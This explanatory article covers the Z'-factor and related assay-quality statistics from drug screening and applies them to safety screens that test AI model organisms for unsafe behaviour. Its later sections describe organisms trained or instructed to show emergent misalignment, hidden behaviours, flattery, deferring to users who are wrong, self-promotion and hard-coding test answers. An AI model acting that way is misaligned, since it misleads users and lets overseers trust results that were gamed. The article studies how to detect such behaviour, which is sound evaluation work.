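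In *Quantitative high-throughput screening*, Inglese, Auld and colleagues (2006) tested 60,793 compounds for effects on pyruvate kinase, an enzyme that produces the cell's fuel molecule, ATP. A second enzyme, luciferase, used the ATP to make light. They tested every compound at seven or more concentrations, from 3.7 nanomoles to 57 micromoles per litre, instead of the usual one, and fitted a curve to the results. Z' averaged 0.87 over the 30-hour run, far above any minimum in common use.

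Inglese and colleagues then used only the readings at 11 micromoles per litre to work out what an ordinary screen would have found. With a threshold three standard deviations from the mean of all the compounds (about 30% activity), the screen would have flagged 1,461 compounds, only 2% of them false positives. But it would have missed 845 compounds with clear concentration–response curves, or 40% of all such compounds. A threshold of six standard deviations (about 60% activity) would have halved the share of false positives but raised the share of missed compounds to 75%. They had excluded compounds that acted only at the highest concentration, so the missed compounds were not just borderline cases.

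This was hard to see from the control wells. If the two controls were equally noisy, a Z' of 0.87 means each had a standard deviation of about 2% of the distance between their means. Three standard deviations would then be about 6.5% activity. The actual threshold was 30% because the researchers calculated it from the compounds, which varied far more than the controls, partly from real activity.

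The single concentration was also a problem. If a compound follows a standard curve and reaches half its full effect at 33 micromoles per litre, it will show only about a quarter of that effect at 11. It might match the positive control at a high enough dose, but at the dose tested its effect was too weak to reach the threshold. Inglese and colleagues chose one dose for this comparison, as an ordinary screen would, and Z' would have been the same however potent the compounds in the library were.

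Even two samples of the same compound could give different results. For 22 active compounds, the collection contained a pair of samples from different suppliers. In about half of these pairs, the measured potencies differed significantly, although repeated runs on the same samples agreed closely. At 2.3 micromoles per litre, one sample of resveratrol would have passed a 50% threshold and the other would have failed, although their curves were similar. Z' does not include this variation because laboratories normally fill all their control wells from the same stock.

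### Do assays with higher scores produce more hits?

Matthew Lloyd, who studies enzymes as drug targets, has argued that laboratories should aim for a Z' of at least 0.75 to 0.8, a stricter standard than 0.5. According to the University of Bath, where he works, Lloyd reviewed papers from 2002 to 2020 and identified 75 hit molecules from enzyme screens that had gone on to the next stage of drug discovery. Assays with a Z' of 0.65 had an average hit rate of 0.22%, compared with 0.83% for assays at 0.8. In *Assay performance and the Z’-factor in HTS*, Lloyd reasons that finding a hit depends strongly on how differently active and inactive compounds behave.

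Lower noise does improve detection, but probably not by enough to explain a nearly fourfold difference. Under the formula for weak compounds, an assay with a Z'-factor of 0.65 already catches practically every compound with half the control's effect, so an assay at 0.8 can hardly do better. For compounds with a quarter of the control's effect, the chance of detection rises from 90% to practically 100%. It rises fourfold, from about 20% to 77%, only for compounds with around an eighth of the control's effect. Lower noise could therefore account for the whole difference only if the extra hits were mostly very weak.

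Some screens do count such weak compounds as hits. *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* reports a screen of 646,275 compounds with a Z' of 0.8 and a threshold of only 11.4% activity. The screen produced 4,820 hits, or 0.75%, close to Lloyd's average for that Z'. A threshold of 30% or 50% would have given fewer hits with the same assay and Z'. In *The “TSH Receptor Glo Assay”*, the Z' was between 0.7 and 0.8, but compounds had to pass on two plates, and the hit rate was 0.13%.

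The choice of library can matter more than either. *A High Throughput Screen for RGS Proteins Using Steady State Monitoring* describes an assay with a score of 0.6 that flagged 59 of 2,320 compounds, or 2.5%. The researchers note that this rate would normally be exceedingly high, but that their library consisted largely of compounds already known to be biologically active. Hit rates also vary with the target. Lloyd told Technology Networks, in *High Throughput Screening Using a More Intelligent Approach for Hit Discovery*, that a typical screen might have a hit rate of 0.5% to 1%, but a difficult target might give less than 0.1%.

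Comparing screens that used the same assay is more informative. *Disruption of NOTCH signaling by a small molecule inhibitor* describes a first screen of about 100,000 compounds, with a Z' of 0.74 and a hit rate of 0.16%. A second screen used the same assay at another site to test 1.78 million compounds, and Z' fell to 0.64 while the hit rate rose to 1%. In *Identification of Small Molecules that Disrupt Signaling*, one site had an average Z' of 0.94 and flagged 0.2% of its compounds, while the other had a Z' of 0.90 and flagged 0.4%. The difference remained after retesting, when the first site confirmed 78 of 86,259 compounds (0.09%) and the second confirmed 630 of 358,484 (0.18%).

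In both comparisons, the screens differed in more than Z'. The two NOTCH screens used different libraries, and the second used a compound discovered in the first as its positive control. The sites in the other study tested their compounds at different concentrations. Two exceptions cannot refute an average over many screens, but they do show that ordinary differences between libraries and procedures can outweigh a difference of 0.1 in Z'. Such differences could also produce a correlation like Lloyd's. For example, enzymes that chemists have studied for decades may have both better positive controls, which raise Z', and more known types of inhibitor in the typical library, which raise the hit rate.

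Lloyd's sample consists of hits that went on to further development, so it leaves out screens that found nothing useful. If low-scoring assays fail more often, the review understates the benefit of a high Z'. But if laboratories were more willing to pursue a low-scoring assay when the target was important and difficult, the target's difficulty could explain the lower hit rate.

A hit rate also includes false positives. With a threshold three standard deviations above the negative mean, about 0.13% of inactive compounds will pass by chance whatever the Z'. That is more than half of Lloyd's average hit rate for assays with a Z' of 0.65. Other false positives come from compounds that interfere with the measurement. *Assay for high-throughput screening of inhibitors of the ASC-PYD inflammasome core filament* reports a screen of 10,100 compounds with a Z' above 0.7 on every plate and six potential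 hits. Four of these were not toxic to cells, and their effects grew with concentration, as a genuine inhibitor's would. A test for interference then showed that the hits were all false positives.

A laboratory could test whether a better Z' causes a screen to find more hits by screening one library twice against the same target, adding noise to one run and setting the threshold by the same rule in both. It would then have to test every compound at several concentrations, as Inglese and colleagues did, to establish which hits the noisier screen had missed. Lloyd's correlation is a good reason to run this experiment, but it does not show how many hits a laboratory would gain by raising an assay's Z' from 0.65 to 0.8.

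### Control quality and follow-up experiments

Lim (2026), in *Predicting Dose–Response Success from Primary Screening Data*, tested whether measurements from control wells help to predict the results of experiments that follow a screen. The data covered 32,971 compound–assay pairs. In each pair, the compound had been through a cheap screen at three concentrations, and researchers had then selected it for a more expensive experiment at 11 concentrations. That experiment gave a reportable potency for 44.5% of the pairs. Lim trained a machine-learning model to predict which pairs would do so, using the results of the cheap screen, the compound's structure, past screening results and the type of assay.

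Lim measured the model's accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive, here a pair that yielded a potency, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.939. It rose to 0.943 when Lim added five measures of assay quality from 516,894 control wells on 16,212 plates: the average and variability of Z', the distance between the control means, and the scatter of each control. Ranking the pairs by their average response in the first screen, without machine learning, gave 0.863.

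This is only indirect evidence about whether Z' predicts hits. The outcome was a usable potency estimate, and 6,750 pairs failed to produce one even though the compound was active. Someone had also selected every pair for being strong or interesting enough, so the data exclude compounds that the screen missed. The original model already included the type of assay and how often it had found activity, so Z' may have repeated information already in the model.

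The compounds' own responses were much more informative. Lim found that, in one test set, following up only the half of the pairs that the model ranked highest would recover 2,619 of the 2,935 pairs that yielded a potency. The recovered pairs had an average peak response of 71% in the first screen, compared with 31% for the 316 missed pairs. As in the simulations and the pyruvate kinase screen, the missed pairs tended to have weak responses.

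### SSMD and AUROC

Several statisticians have proposed measures with a clearer meaning than Z'. The best known is the strictly standardized mean difference, or SSMD. Xiaohua Douglas Zhang, a biostatistician who is not the Zhang of the 1999 paper, put it forward as a quality measure for RNA interference screens in *A pair of new statistical parameters for quality control in RNA interference* (2007). It divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation of that difference:

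SSMD = (mean of positive controls − mean of negative controls) ÷ √(SD of positive controls² + SD of negative controls²)

For the example plate, with means of 100 and 10 and standard deviations of 5 and 4, SSMD is 90 ÷ √41, or 14.1. If the standard deviations are 1 and 8 instead, Z' is still 0.7, but SSMD falls to 11.2. SSMD therefore depends partly on how the noise is divided between the controls, though swapping their standard deviations does not change it.

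SSMD is useful mainly because it relates directly to probability. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive control has a higher reading than a random negative control, is Φ(SSMD). If both groups are also equally noisy, SSMD is 4.24 ÷ (1 − Z'). At Z' = 0, SSMD is therefore 4.24 and the AUROC is 0.99999, which means the positive control would have the lower reading in about one of every 100,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative control.

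A control AUROC close to 1 is very weak evidence that an assay will detect weaker candidates. Assays at Z' = 0 and Z' = 0.5 both have a control AUROC above 0.9999, but the first detects 7% of compounds with a quarter of the positive control's effect and the second detects 50%. Z' is more useful here because it keeps rising after the controls stop overlapping, and the extra separation makes weaker compounds detectable.

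A laboratory could instead calculate the AUROC for a weak compound against the negative controls, but this can also be misleading. At Z' = 0.5, a compound with a tenth of the positive control's effect has an AUROC of 0.80, yet only 4% of its readings pass a threshold of three standard deviations. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a screen of a large library has to use a strict one.

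Zhang (2026), in *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays*, deals with this by deriving sensitivity at a fixed specificity. If readings follow bell curves with equal noise,

sensitivity = Φ(√2 × SSMD − Φ⁻¹(specificity))

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. For a specificity of 99.87%, Φ⁻¹ is 3. The SSMD between the negative control and a compound with a fraction f of the positive control's effect is f times that of the positive control. Putting both into Zhang's equation gives the formula for weak compounds at the start of this section.

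Zhang applied the equations to a search for human genes that affect the hepatitis C virus. The screen measured about 22,000 pieces of interfering RNA once each, on 97 plates that each had 16 positive and 16 negative controls. Zhang kept the 83 plates whose controls gave convincing evidence that the true SSMD was at least 3. With equal noise, an SSMD of 3 corresponds to a Z' of −0.41, so this test is much more lenient than the usual cutoff.

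On those plates, Zhang counted an RNA as a hit if its SSMD from the negative reference was at least 1.96 in either direction. This gave 269 RNAs that inhibited the virus and 793 that had the opposite effect. An SSMD of 1.96 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.975 and to a sensitivity of 79% at a specificity of 97.5%. Requiring a sensitivity above 80% instead gave nearly the same counts, 260 and 748.

Sensitivity here means the estimated chance that another reading of one particular RNA would pass the threshold. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning in a screen, and it does not show what share of all the genes that matter the screen found. The estimate is also very uncertain when it comes from a single well. If the mean and standard deviation of the negative reference are known exactly, an RNA with a measured SSMD of 1.96 could have a true value anywhere between about 0.6 and 3.3 (95% confidence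 interval), which corresponds to a sensitivity between 13% and 99.7%. Zhang provides exact confidence intervals for this reason, and notes that unequal noise or readings that do not follow a bell curve could make the estimates inaccurate.

### Measuring the overlap directly

In *GSSMD*, Park and Khan (2020) proposed a measure that does not assume a bell curve, the generalized SSMD (GSSMD). Its size is 1 minus the proportion of overlap between the histograms of the positive and negative controls, and its sign shows which group has the higher mean. The GSSMD is 1 or −1 when the groups do not overlap and 0 when they are identical. Park and Khan suggest a minimum of 0.95 for an acceptable assay, which corresponds to an overlap of 5%.

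The table puts the measures on one scale, assuming bell curves with equal noise. The last two rows compare weak compounds with the negative control in an assay whose Z' is 0.5.

| Groups compared | Distance in standard deviations | Z' | SSMD | AUROC | GSSMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls at the usual Z' cutoff | 12 | 0.5 | 8.5 | practically 1 | practically 1 |
| Controls at Z' = 0 | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.99999 | 0.997 |
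| Controls at SSMD = 3 | 4.2 | −0.41 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Controls at GSSMD = 0.95 | 3.9 | −0.53 | 2.8 | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| Quarter-effect compound and negative control | 3 | −1 | 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Tenth-effect compound and negative control | 1.2 | −4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

GSSMD is most useful when the readings are skewed or contain outliers. Park and Khan simulated controls with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values and is common in biology. The assay was acceptable by GSSMD in one of their settings, but Z' and SSMD stayed below their cutoffs of 0.5 and 3 in all of them. In another simulation, they started with two identical groups of 1,000 readings and replaced up to 30% of one group with outliers. Z' changed sharply. When the outliers were far enough away, GSSMD settled at the percentage of readings they had replaced, which is much easier to interpret.

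But GSSMD needs more data. Even when two groups come from the same distribution, their histograms will differ by chance, so the score is rarely exactly zero. Park and Khan found that the score became stable above about 100 readings, and that with 10 or fewer it gave no meaningful result when the measurements were noisy, so they suggest combining several batches. On a plate with 16 wells of each control, one well is more than 6% of its group, so a laboratory would have to pool several plates before it could apply a cutoff of 5% overlap.

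## How could the Z'-factor be calculated for a safety screen of AI models?

To calculate Z' for a safety screen, a developer needs unsafe models as positive controls, models taken to be safe as negative controls, and a score from the screen for each model. The arithmetic is the same as for a plate, but deciding which variation counts as noise is hard. In the example below, which uses invented rates, the same screen has a Z' of 0.74 or about zero, depending on that decision.

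### Choosing what to measure

Bloom, the tool from Gupta and colleagues, can report the mean of the judge's scores as well as the elicitation rate, which is the share of rollouts scoring 7 or more. If the judge gave 9 to every rollout with the behaviour and 2 to every other rollout, the mean score would be 2 + 7 × the elicitation rate. Z' would be the same for both measures, because they would differ only in their units. Real judges give more varied scores. If the scores varied around 9 and 2 with a standard deviation of one point, the Z' of the mean score in the example would fall from 0.48 to 0.43, while the elicitation rate would hardly change.

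The mean score shows partial misbehaviour better than the elicitation rate does. A model whose rollouts all score 5 or 6 has an elicitation rate of zero, just like one whose rollouts all score 1. But the middle scores are the least reliable. When Gupta and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.1's scores with their own on 40 transcripts, the two sets of scores agreed most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale. The elicitation rate therefore suits clear-cut behaviours, and the example uses it.

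The developer also has to decide what counts as one measurement. A single rollout gives only a yes or a no, so the useful unit is the full set of rollouts that each candidate will get. Laboratories likewise calculate Z' for the number of wells that each compound will get.

### One unsafe model and one safe model

Suppose the unsafe control misbehaves in 60% of rollouts and the safe control in 4%. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent rollouts, its measured rate has a standard deviation of √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). This variation, called binomial noise, is why 50 tosses of a fair coin may give 22 heads one time and 27 the next. The calculation below uses 50 rollouts per measurement.

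1. Standard deviation of the unsafe control: √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50) = 0.069
2. Standard deviation of the safe control: √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 50) = 0.028
3. Distance between the means: 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56
4. Z' = 1 − 3 × (0.069 + 0.028) ÷ 0.56 = 0.48

With 200 rollouts, the noise halves and Z' rises to 0.74. For this pair of models, Z' is 1 − 3.67 ÷ √n, where n is the number of rollouts, so 54 rollouts are enough to reach the usual cutoff of 0.5.

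Under this formula, the score rises towards 1 as the developer runs more rollouts per measurement. Two models with failure rates of 5% and 4% would also reach 0.5 with about 62,000 rollouts per measurement, although few people would call one of them unsafe and the other safe.

Repeating one pair of models is nevertheless closest to laboratory practice. On the validation plates that Kraybill recommends, all the wells of one control normally hold the same substance. A Z' calculated this way measures repeatability, which is whether each of the two models would get a similar score if screened again. It does not measure whether the screen separates unsafe models in general from safe ones.

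### Many different models

To learn about kinds of model, the developer needs many models of each kind, because a thousand rollouts of one model organism are still a sample of one organism. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that the model is the experimental unit in a comparison of models, and that analysing its individual responses as though they were independent participants is an error called pseudoreplication.

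Now suppose the developer has many unsafe controls, whose true rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and many safe controls, whose true rates average 4% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if unlimited rollouts removed all the binomial noise,

Z' = 1 − 3 × (0.15 + 0.03) ÷ 0.56 = 0.04

With a limited number of rollouts, both sources of variation matter, and their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add.

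| Rollouts per measurement | Z', one pair of models repeated | Z', many different models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.16 | −0.49 |
| 50 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.04 would fail most laboratory cutoffs, but this screen still separates its two groups well. If the rates in each group follow a bell curve, SSMD is 3.7, and a random unsafe model has a higher rate than a random safe one in all but about one of 8,000 comparisons. Bray and Carpenter (2017), in *Advanced Assay Development Guidelines for Image-Based High Content Screening and Analysis*, a chapter of the Assay Guidance Manual, grade SSMD according to the strength of the positive control. They would rate 3.7 as excellent for a strong control, good for a very strong one and inferior for an extremely strong one. But the clear band is narrow, running only from 13% to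 15%, so any unsafe model much milder than the controls would have a rate typical of safe models.

The assumed 15 points are roughly in line with one set of measurements. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They measured the rise in eight unsafe behaviours as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The average rise for each model ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 across the eight models. Each model's average covers 13 fine-tuned copies, so single copies probably differ more. The researchers trained each copy only once, so their results don't show how much the rise would change if the same training were repeated.

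Controls that resemble one another can vary much less. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports three model organisms, medical, finance and sports, that gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 1,344 responses each. The standard deviation of these rates is 4.3 points. Since all three models answered the same 168 prompts, rollout noise alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. If the unsafe controls in the example varied by 4.3 points instead of 15, Z' with unlimited rollouts would be 0.61. A developer can therefore raise Z' by choosing similar controls, but this makes it less informative about any other unsafe model.

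Selecting controls by their results has a similar effect. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a suite of organisms with varied hidden behaviours and training methods, which could supply the variety that a useful Z' needs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a detection method on seven of these organisms. They had used preregistered criteria to select the seven by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the ordinary model. Such selection is reasonable, because an organism that did not learn its behaviour is not a positive control. But if the developer in the example discarded every organism with a rate below 50%, about a quarter of them, Z' with unlimited rollouts would rise from 0.04 to 0.33 without any change to the screen. A report of Z' should therefore state how many organisms were discarded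 and by what rule.

Bray and Carpenter warn screeners against choosing very strong controls just to pass a Z' cutoff, and recommend milder controls or decreasing doses of a strong one. A developer could build organisms of several strengths, but should calculate Z' separately for each, because pooling them would count the differences between strengths as noise. A single organism with a rate of 20%, compared with the 4% control, has a Z' of −0.58 with 50 rollouts and 0.21 with 200.

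### How many models?

The developer can estimate the two sources of variation separately, as variance components. In the example with 50 rollouts, the measured rates of the unsafe models have a variance of about 0.0269. Binomial noise accounts for 0.0044 of this, on average. Subtracting it leaves 0.0225, and the square root of that is the 15-point spread between models. With 200 rollouts per model, rollout noise contributes less than 5% of the variance among the unsafe models, so money is better spent on testing more organisms than on running each one for longer.

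Estimating Z' accurately requires many models. If the true Z' is 0.04, an estimate from ten unsafe and ten safe models will typically be off by about 0.2, even with unlimited rollouts. With a hundred of each, the typical error falls to about 0.06. When only a few models are available, *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating the comparison as a description of those models alone.

### Rates near zero and lopsided scores

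A safe model with a true failure rate of 4% will show no failures in 50 rollouts about 13% of the time. Its measured rate and binomial standard deviation are then both zero, which raises Z' from 0.48 to 0.65 although the developer has learned nothing new about the screen. *Large-scale microfluidics providing high-resolution and high-throughput screening of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a laboratory example from a microscope screen of worms for clumps of protein. The negative controls measured 0.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000, so the reported Z' of 0.8 depends entirely on the scatter of the positive controls.

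*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines the same fault in the error bars of AI evaluations. The usual error bar shrinks to nothing when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which does not shrink in this way, or a Bayesian interval. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval also avoids the fault but tends to be wider than necessary. With no failures in 50 rollouts, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 7% under all three methods. If the safe control's rate were that high, Z' would be 0.40. A developer who saw no failures should therefore report a Z' of 0.65 only with a warning that the true value may be as low as 0.40.

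Binomial probabilities also show that the three-standard-deviation rule is inaccurate here. For the 4% control, three standard deviations above the mean is 12.3%, so a model would have to fail in at least 7 of 50 rollouts to exceed that threshold. The safe control would do so by chance about once in 280 measurements, rather than once in 740 as on a bell curve, because binomial counts near zero have a longer tail on the high side. The error rate at each possible threshold is easy to calculate directly in this case, without using standard deviations.

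Differences between models are also lopsided. Safe models' true rates cannot follow a bell curve with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 points, because some rates would be negative. If they follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, about 1.4% of safe models have true rates more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is ten times as many as on a bell curve.

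Bray and Carpenter describe a one-tailed Z' for skewed data, which calculates each standard deviation only from the samples that lie between the two groups' medians. It gives a higher score than the standard Z' when the long tails point away from the other group. In a safety screen, the long tail of the safe models points towards the unsafe ones, so the one-tailed version would usually, and rightly, give a lower score.

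Transforming the rates is a less satisfactory fix. A standard transformation for proportions, the arcsine of the square root, makes binomial noise nearly the same at every rate. For the pair of models with 50 rollouts, it changes Z' from 0.48 to 0.38. Bray and Carpenter note that transformations can also make Z' artificially high. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which such a transformation does not change. It also does not require the scores to follow a bell curve. But AUROC is 1 whenever the groups do not overlap, which may happen by luck when there are few models. If a screen flags all ten of ten unsafe models, the exact binomial interval for its sensitivity to models of that kind still extends down to 69%. GSSMD, the overlap measure from Park and Khan, would need about 100 models to give a stable score.

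### Noise from scenarios

The binomial formula assumes that every rollout is an independent draw, but rollouts come from scenarios, and some scenarios provoke a behaviour much more easily than others. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores were steady for scenarios that nearly always or hardly ever provoked the behaviour, but varied a great deal for those in between.

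In an extreme case, 30 of 50 scenarios would always make the unsafe model misbehave and the other 20 never would. Every repeat of those 50 scenarios would give a rate of exactly 60%. But a new set of 50 scenarios would give a different rate, and the standard deviation between sets would be the full 0.069. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls variation between answers to the same question "prediction noise" and variation due to the choice of questions "data noise". Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. A developer who wants Z' to apply beyond one list of scenarios has to generate new scenarios for each repeat.

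Near-copies of a scenario also add less information than new scenarios. With one of Bloom's settings, 50 rollouts come from ten distinct scenarios, each with four variations. If each model behaved identically in all five versions of a scenario, the 50 rollouts would provide only as much information as ten, and Z' for the pair of models would be −0.16 instead of 0.48. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) accounts for this kind of dependence by resampling whole groups of related tasks, and labels the ordinary Wilson interval as too narrow.

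Using the same scenarios for both models can reduce the noise in a comparison, because an unusually provocative scenario affects both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points before the gap is statistically significant. Pairing the answers and averaging repeated ones lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Z' cannot account for the pairing because it adds the two standard deviations, but SSMD can. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (Zhang, 2026) gives the general form of SSMD, which subtracts twice the covariance of the two groups (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) from the sum of their variances before taking the square root. This form would suit organisms tested alongside the ordinary models they came from.

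### Noise from the judge

Some judges give different scores when they score the same transcript more than once. Gupta and colleagues had several models score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. More rollouts average out this noise, but they don't correct for a judge that is consistently strict or lenient.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate the two in a formula for the variance of a model's score. With n scenarios, m rollouts of each, and K judges chosen at random from a panel of T, it is

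scenario variance ÷ n + rollout variance ÷ (n × m) + residual variance ÷ (n × m × K) + judge variance ÷ K × (T − K) ÷ (T − 1)

The last term contains neither n nor m, so only adding judges can reduce it. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks, this term made up more than 94% of the variance when one judge scored one rollout per task.

If a judge gave every model an extra point, Z' for the mean score would not change, just as a constant glow in every well would not change it in an assay. The extra point would affect Z' for the elicitation rate, because it would push some rollouts over the threshold of 7. Judges can also score some models too high and others too low. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Gemini 3 Flash 2.69 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on a ten-point scale, whereas Qwen, acting as judge, gave the two equal scores. These scores measure quality, not safety, but a judge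 with similar biases in a safety screen could create or hide a gap between controls.

Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the rollouts, which cancels the average differences between judges. This costs no more than using one judge if they all charge the same. Rotation cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that a developer who uses one judge with one prompt cannot estimate a variance component for the judge, and the judge's errors become mixed up with real differences between responses. Repeating the judge's run does not help, because agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that one combination of prompt and judge (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026).

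Z' also depends on the model that plays the user. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, an organism with a quirk called increasing pep scored about 6 points above the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 conducted the conversations, but about 1 point above it when GPT-5 conducted them from the same scenarios. Z' therefore describes the whole procedure, and a developer who replaces the judge or the simulated user should recalculate it, as a laboratory would after changing its equipment.

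### Screens with several readouts

Most safety screens look for more than one behaviour, and each behaviour has its own Z'-factor. These values can differ widely within one screen. *A high-content image-based drug screen of clinical compounds*, a search for drugs against adenovirus, reports Z'-factors for five readouts from the same two plates. Three of them, including the number of infected cell nuclei, had Z'-factors between 0.30 and 0.57. The Z'-factor was around zero for the total virus signal and as low as −8.10 for the count of all nuclei.

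A single overall rate can miss unsafe changes. Domingues and colleagues compared scores on their eight behaviours with the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on one set of faulty mathematics answers had an average rate of zero on the standard questions, but their deception score had risen by 0.31.

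In 2010, Anne Kümmel and colleagues extended Z' to such cases by combining several readouts into one weighted sum and calculating Z' from the sum. Zhang does the same for SSMD and derives the weights that make it as large as possible. For two independent groups, the weights are

(covariance matrix of group 1 + covariance matrix of group 2)⁻¹ × (difference between the groups' means)

A readout gets more weight if it separates the groups widely, and less if it is noisy or repeats what another readout shows. If the readouts are uncorrelated, the square of the best combined SSMD is the sum of the squares of the individual SSMDs, so two readouts that each have an SSMD of 2 give a combined SSMD of about 2.8.

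If a developer chooses the weights and calculates the score on the same models, the score will be too high, and Zhang shows that the error grows with the number of readouts. Suppose a developer has ten unsafe and ten safe models and eight readouts, none of which differs between the groups. By Zhang's formula for equally variable groups, the squared SSMD of the best combination will average 1.6, which corresponds to an SSMD of about 1.3 and an apparent AUROC of 0.90. With one such readout, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.63. Zhang provides a correction, but it is safer to choose the weights on one set of models and calculate the score on another.

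Weighted sums have a further weakness when unsafe models fail in different ways. For example, eight organisms might each show a different behaviour in 60% of rollouts and the other seven behaviours at the normal rate of 4%. With 50 rollouts per behaviour, each organism has a Z' of 0.48 on its own behaviour. But each organism's average rate across all eight behaviours is 11%, compared with 4% for a safe model, and Z' for that average is 0.04.

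It would be better to flag a model that reaches the threshold on any one behaviour. This gives a safe model eight chances to be flagged by accident. With a threshold of 7 failures in 50 rollouts, nearly 3% of safe models would be flagged if the eight results were independent. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers this to 0.6% and barely affects the detection of models with a 60% failure rate. The developer would then report a Z' for each behaviour, using organisms built to show it. Bray and Carpenter likewise say that screens with many readouts may need a different positive control for each class of outcome.

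### Signal-to-noise ratios for benchmarks

Researchers who build language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have developed scores similar to Z'. The most similar is in *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints of its training. It divides both by the mean score, then takes the ratio of signal to noise.

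For two models with equal noise, Z' would be 1 − 6 ÷ this ratio, so a ratio of 12 corresponds to a Z' of 0.5. With larger groups, differences between unsafe models count as noise in Z', but Heineman and colleagues count all differences between models as signal because a benchmark is supposed to rank them. The 15-point spread in the example therefore lowers Z' but would raise the benchmark ratio. The ratio is also calculated without known good or bad models, so it cannot show whether the differences are related to safety.

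Other measures of benchmark quality are less similar to Z'. *Benchmark^2* (2026) divides the standard deviation of the models' scores by their mean, then multiplies by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than 0.02. It classifies results above 0.4 as good. In a safety screen, where most rates are close to zero, dividing by the mean can make the result absurdly high. If 99 models never misbehaved and one did so in 2 of 50 rollouts, the result would be 1.4. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also combines the spread of scores with differences between pairs. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) defines signal-to-noise ratio as one model's mean score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints. This ratio measures stability, and it could be high even if the benchmark gave every model the same score.

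Developers often train small models on different data and use their ranking to decide which data to use for a large one. Heineman and colleagues also tested whether their signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often the small models' ranking matches that of larger ones. Across a set of standard benchmarks, the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in this agreement. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with it.

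Removing a benchmark's noisiest parts can improve it. Keeping only 16 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gave a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and raised the accuracy of decisions based on the benchmark by 2.6%. Developers of safety screens should be more careful with this method, because a scenario that only occasionally brings out a failure will look noisy. Removing it would improve the screen's score but make that failure harder to find.

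A developer could test Z' in a similar way by calculating it for several screens with one set of organisms, then counting how many organisms each screen detects in a second set built by other people. If the screens with higher Z' did not detect more of them, developers would have little reason to calculate Z' for safety screens.

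## How well have safety screens separated known good models from known bad ones?

Several teams have run a safety screen on models with known flaws, but none reported a Z'-factor. Screens that look for a specific behaviour usually score the flawed model higher than the ordinary one, while those that have to discover an unknown flaw miss it much more often. Few studies included enough safe models to measure false alarms.

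### Bloom's ten quirks

Gupta and colleagues ran the experiment most like a plate of controls. They compared ten model organisms, each instructed to show a quirk such as flattery or deferring to users who are wrong, with the same models without instructions. They ran three suites of 50 rollouts on each model, then repeated the experiment with example transcripts to guide the scenarios. Bloom clearly separated the two models for nine of the ten quirks, and the examples made no noticeable difference.

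Anthropic's announcement of Bloom includes a chart of the elicitation rates, which is enough for a rough estimate of Z'. The table uses approximate rates for four quirks and the binomial noise of one suite of 50 rollouts.

| Quirk | Ordinary model | Instructed model | Estimated Z' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending the dignity of objects | near 0% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Deferring to users | near 0% | 44% | 0.52 |
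| Hard-coding test answers | 39% | 87% | 0.27 |
| Self-promotion | 65% | 57% | −4.2 |

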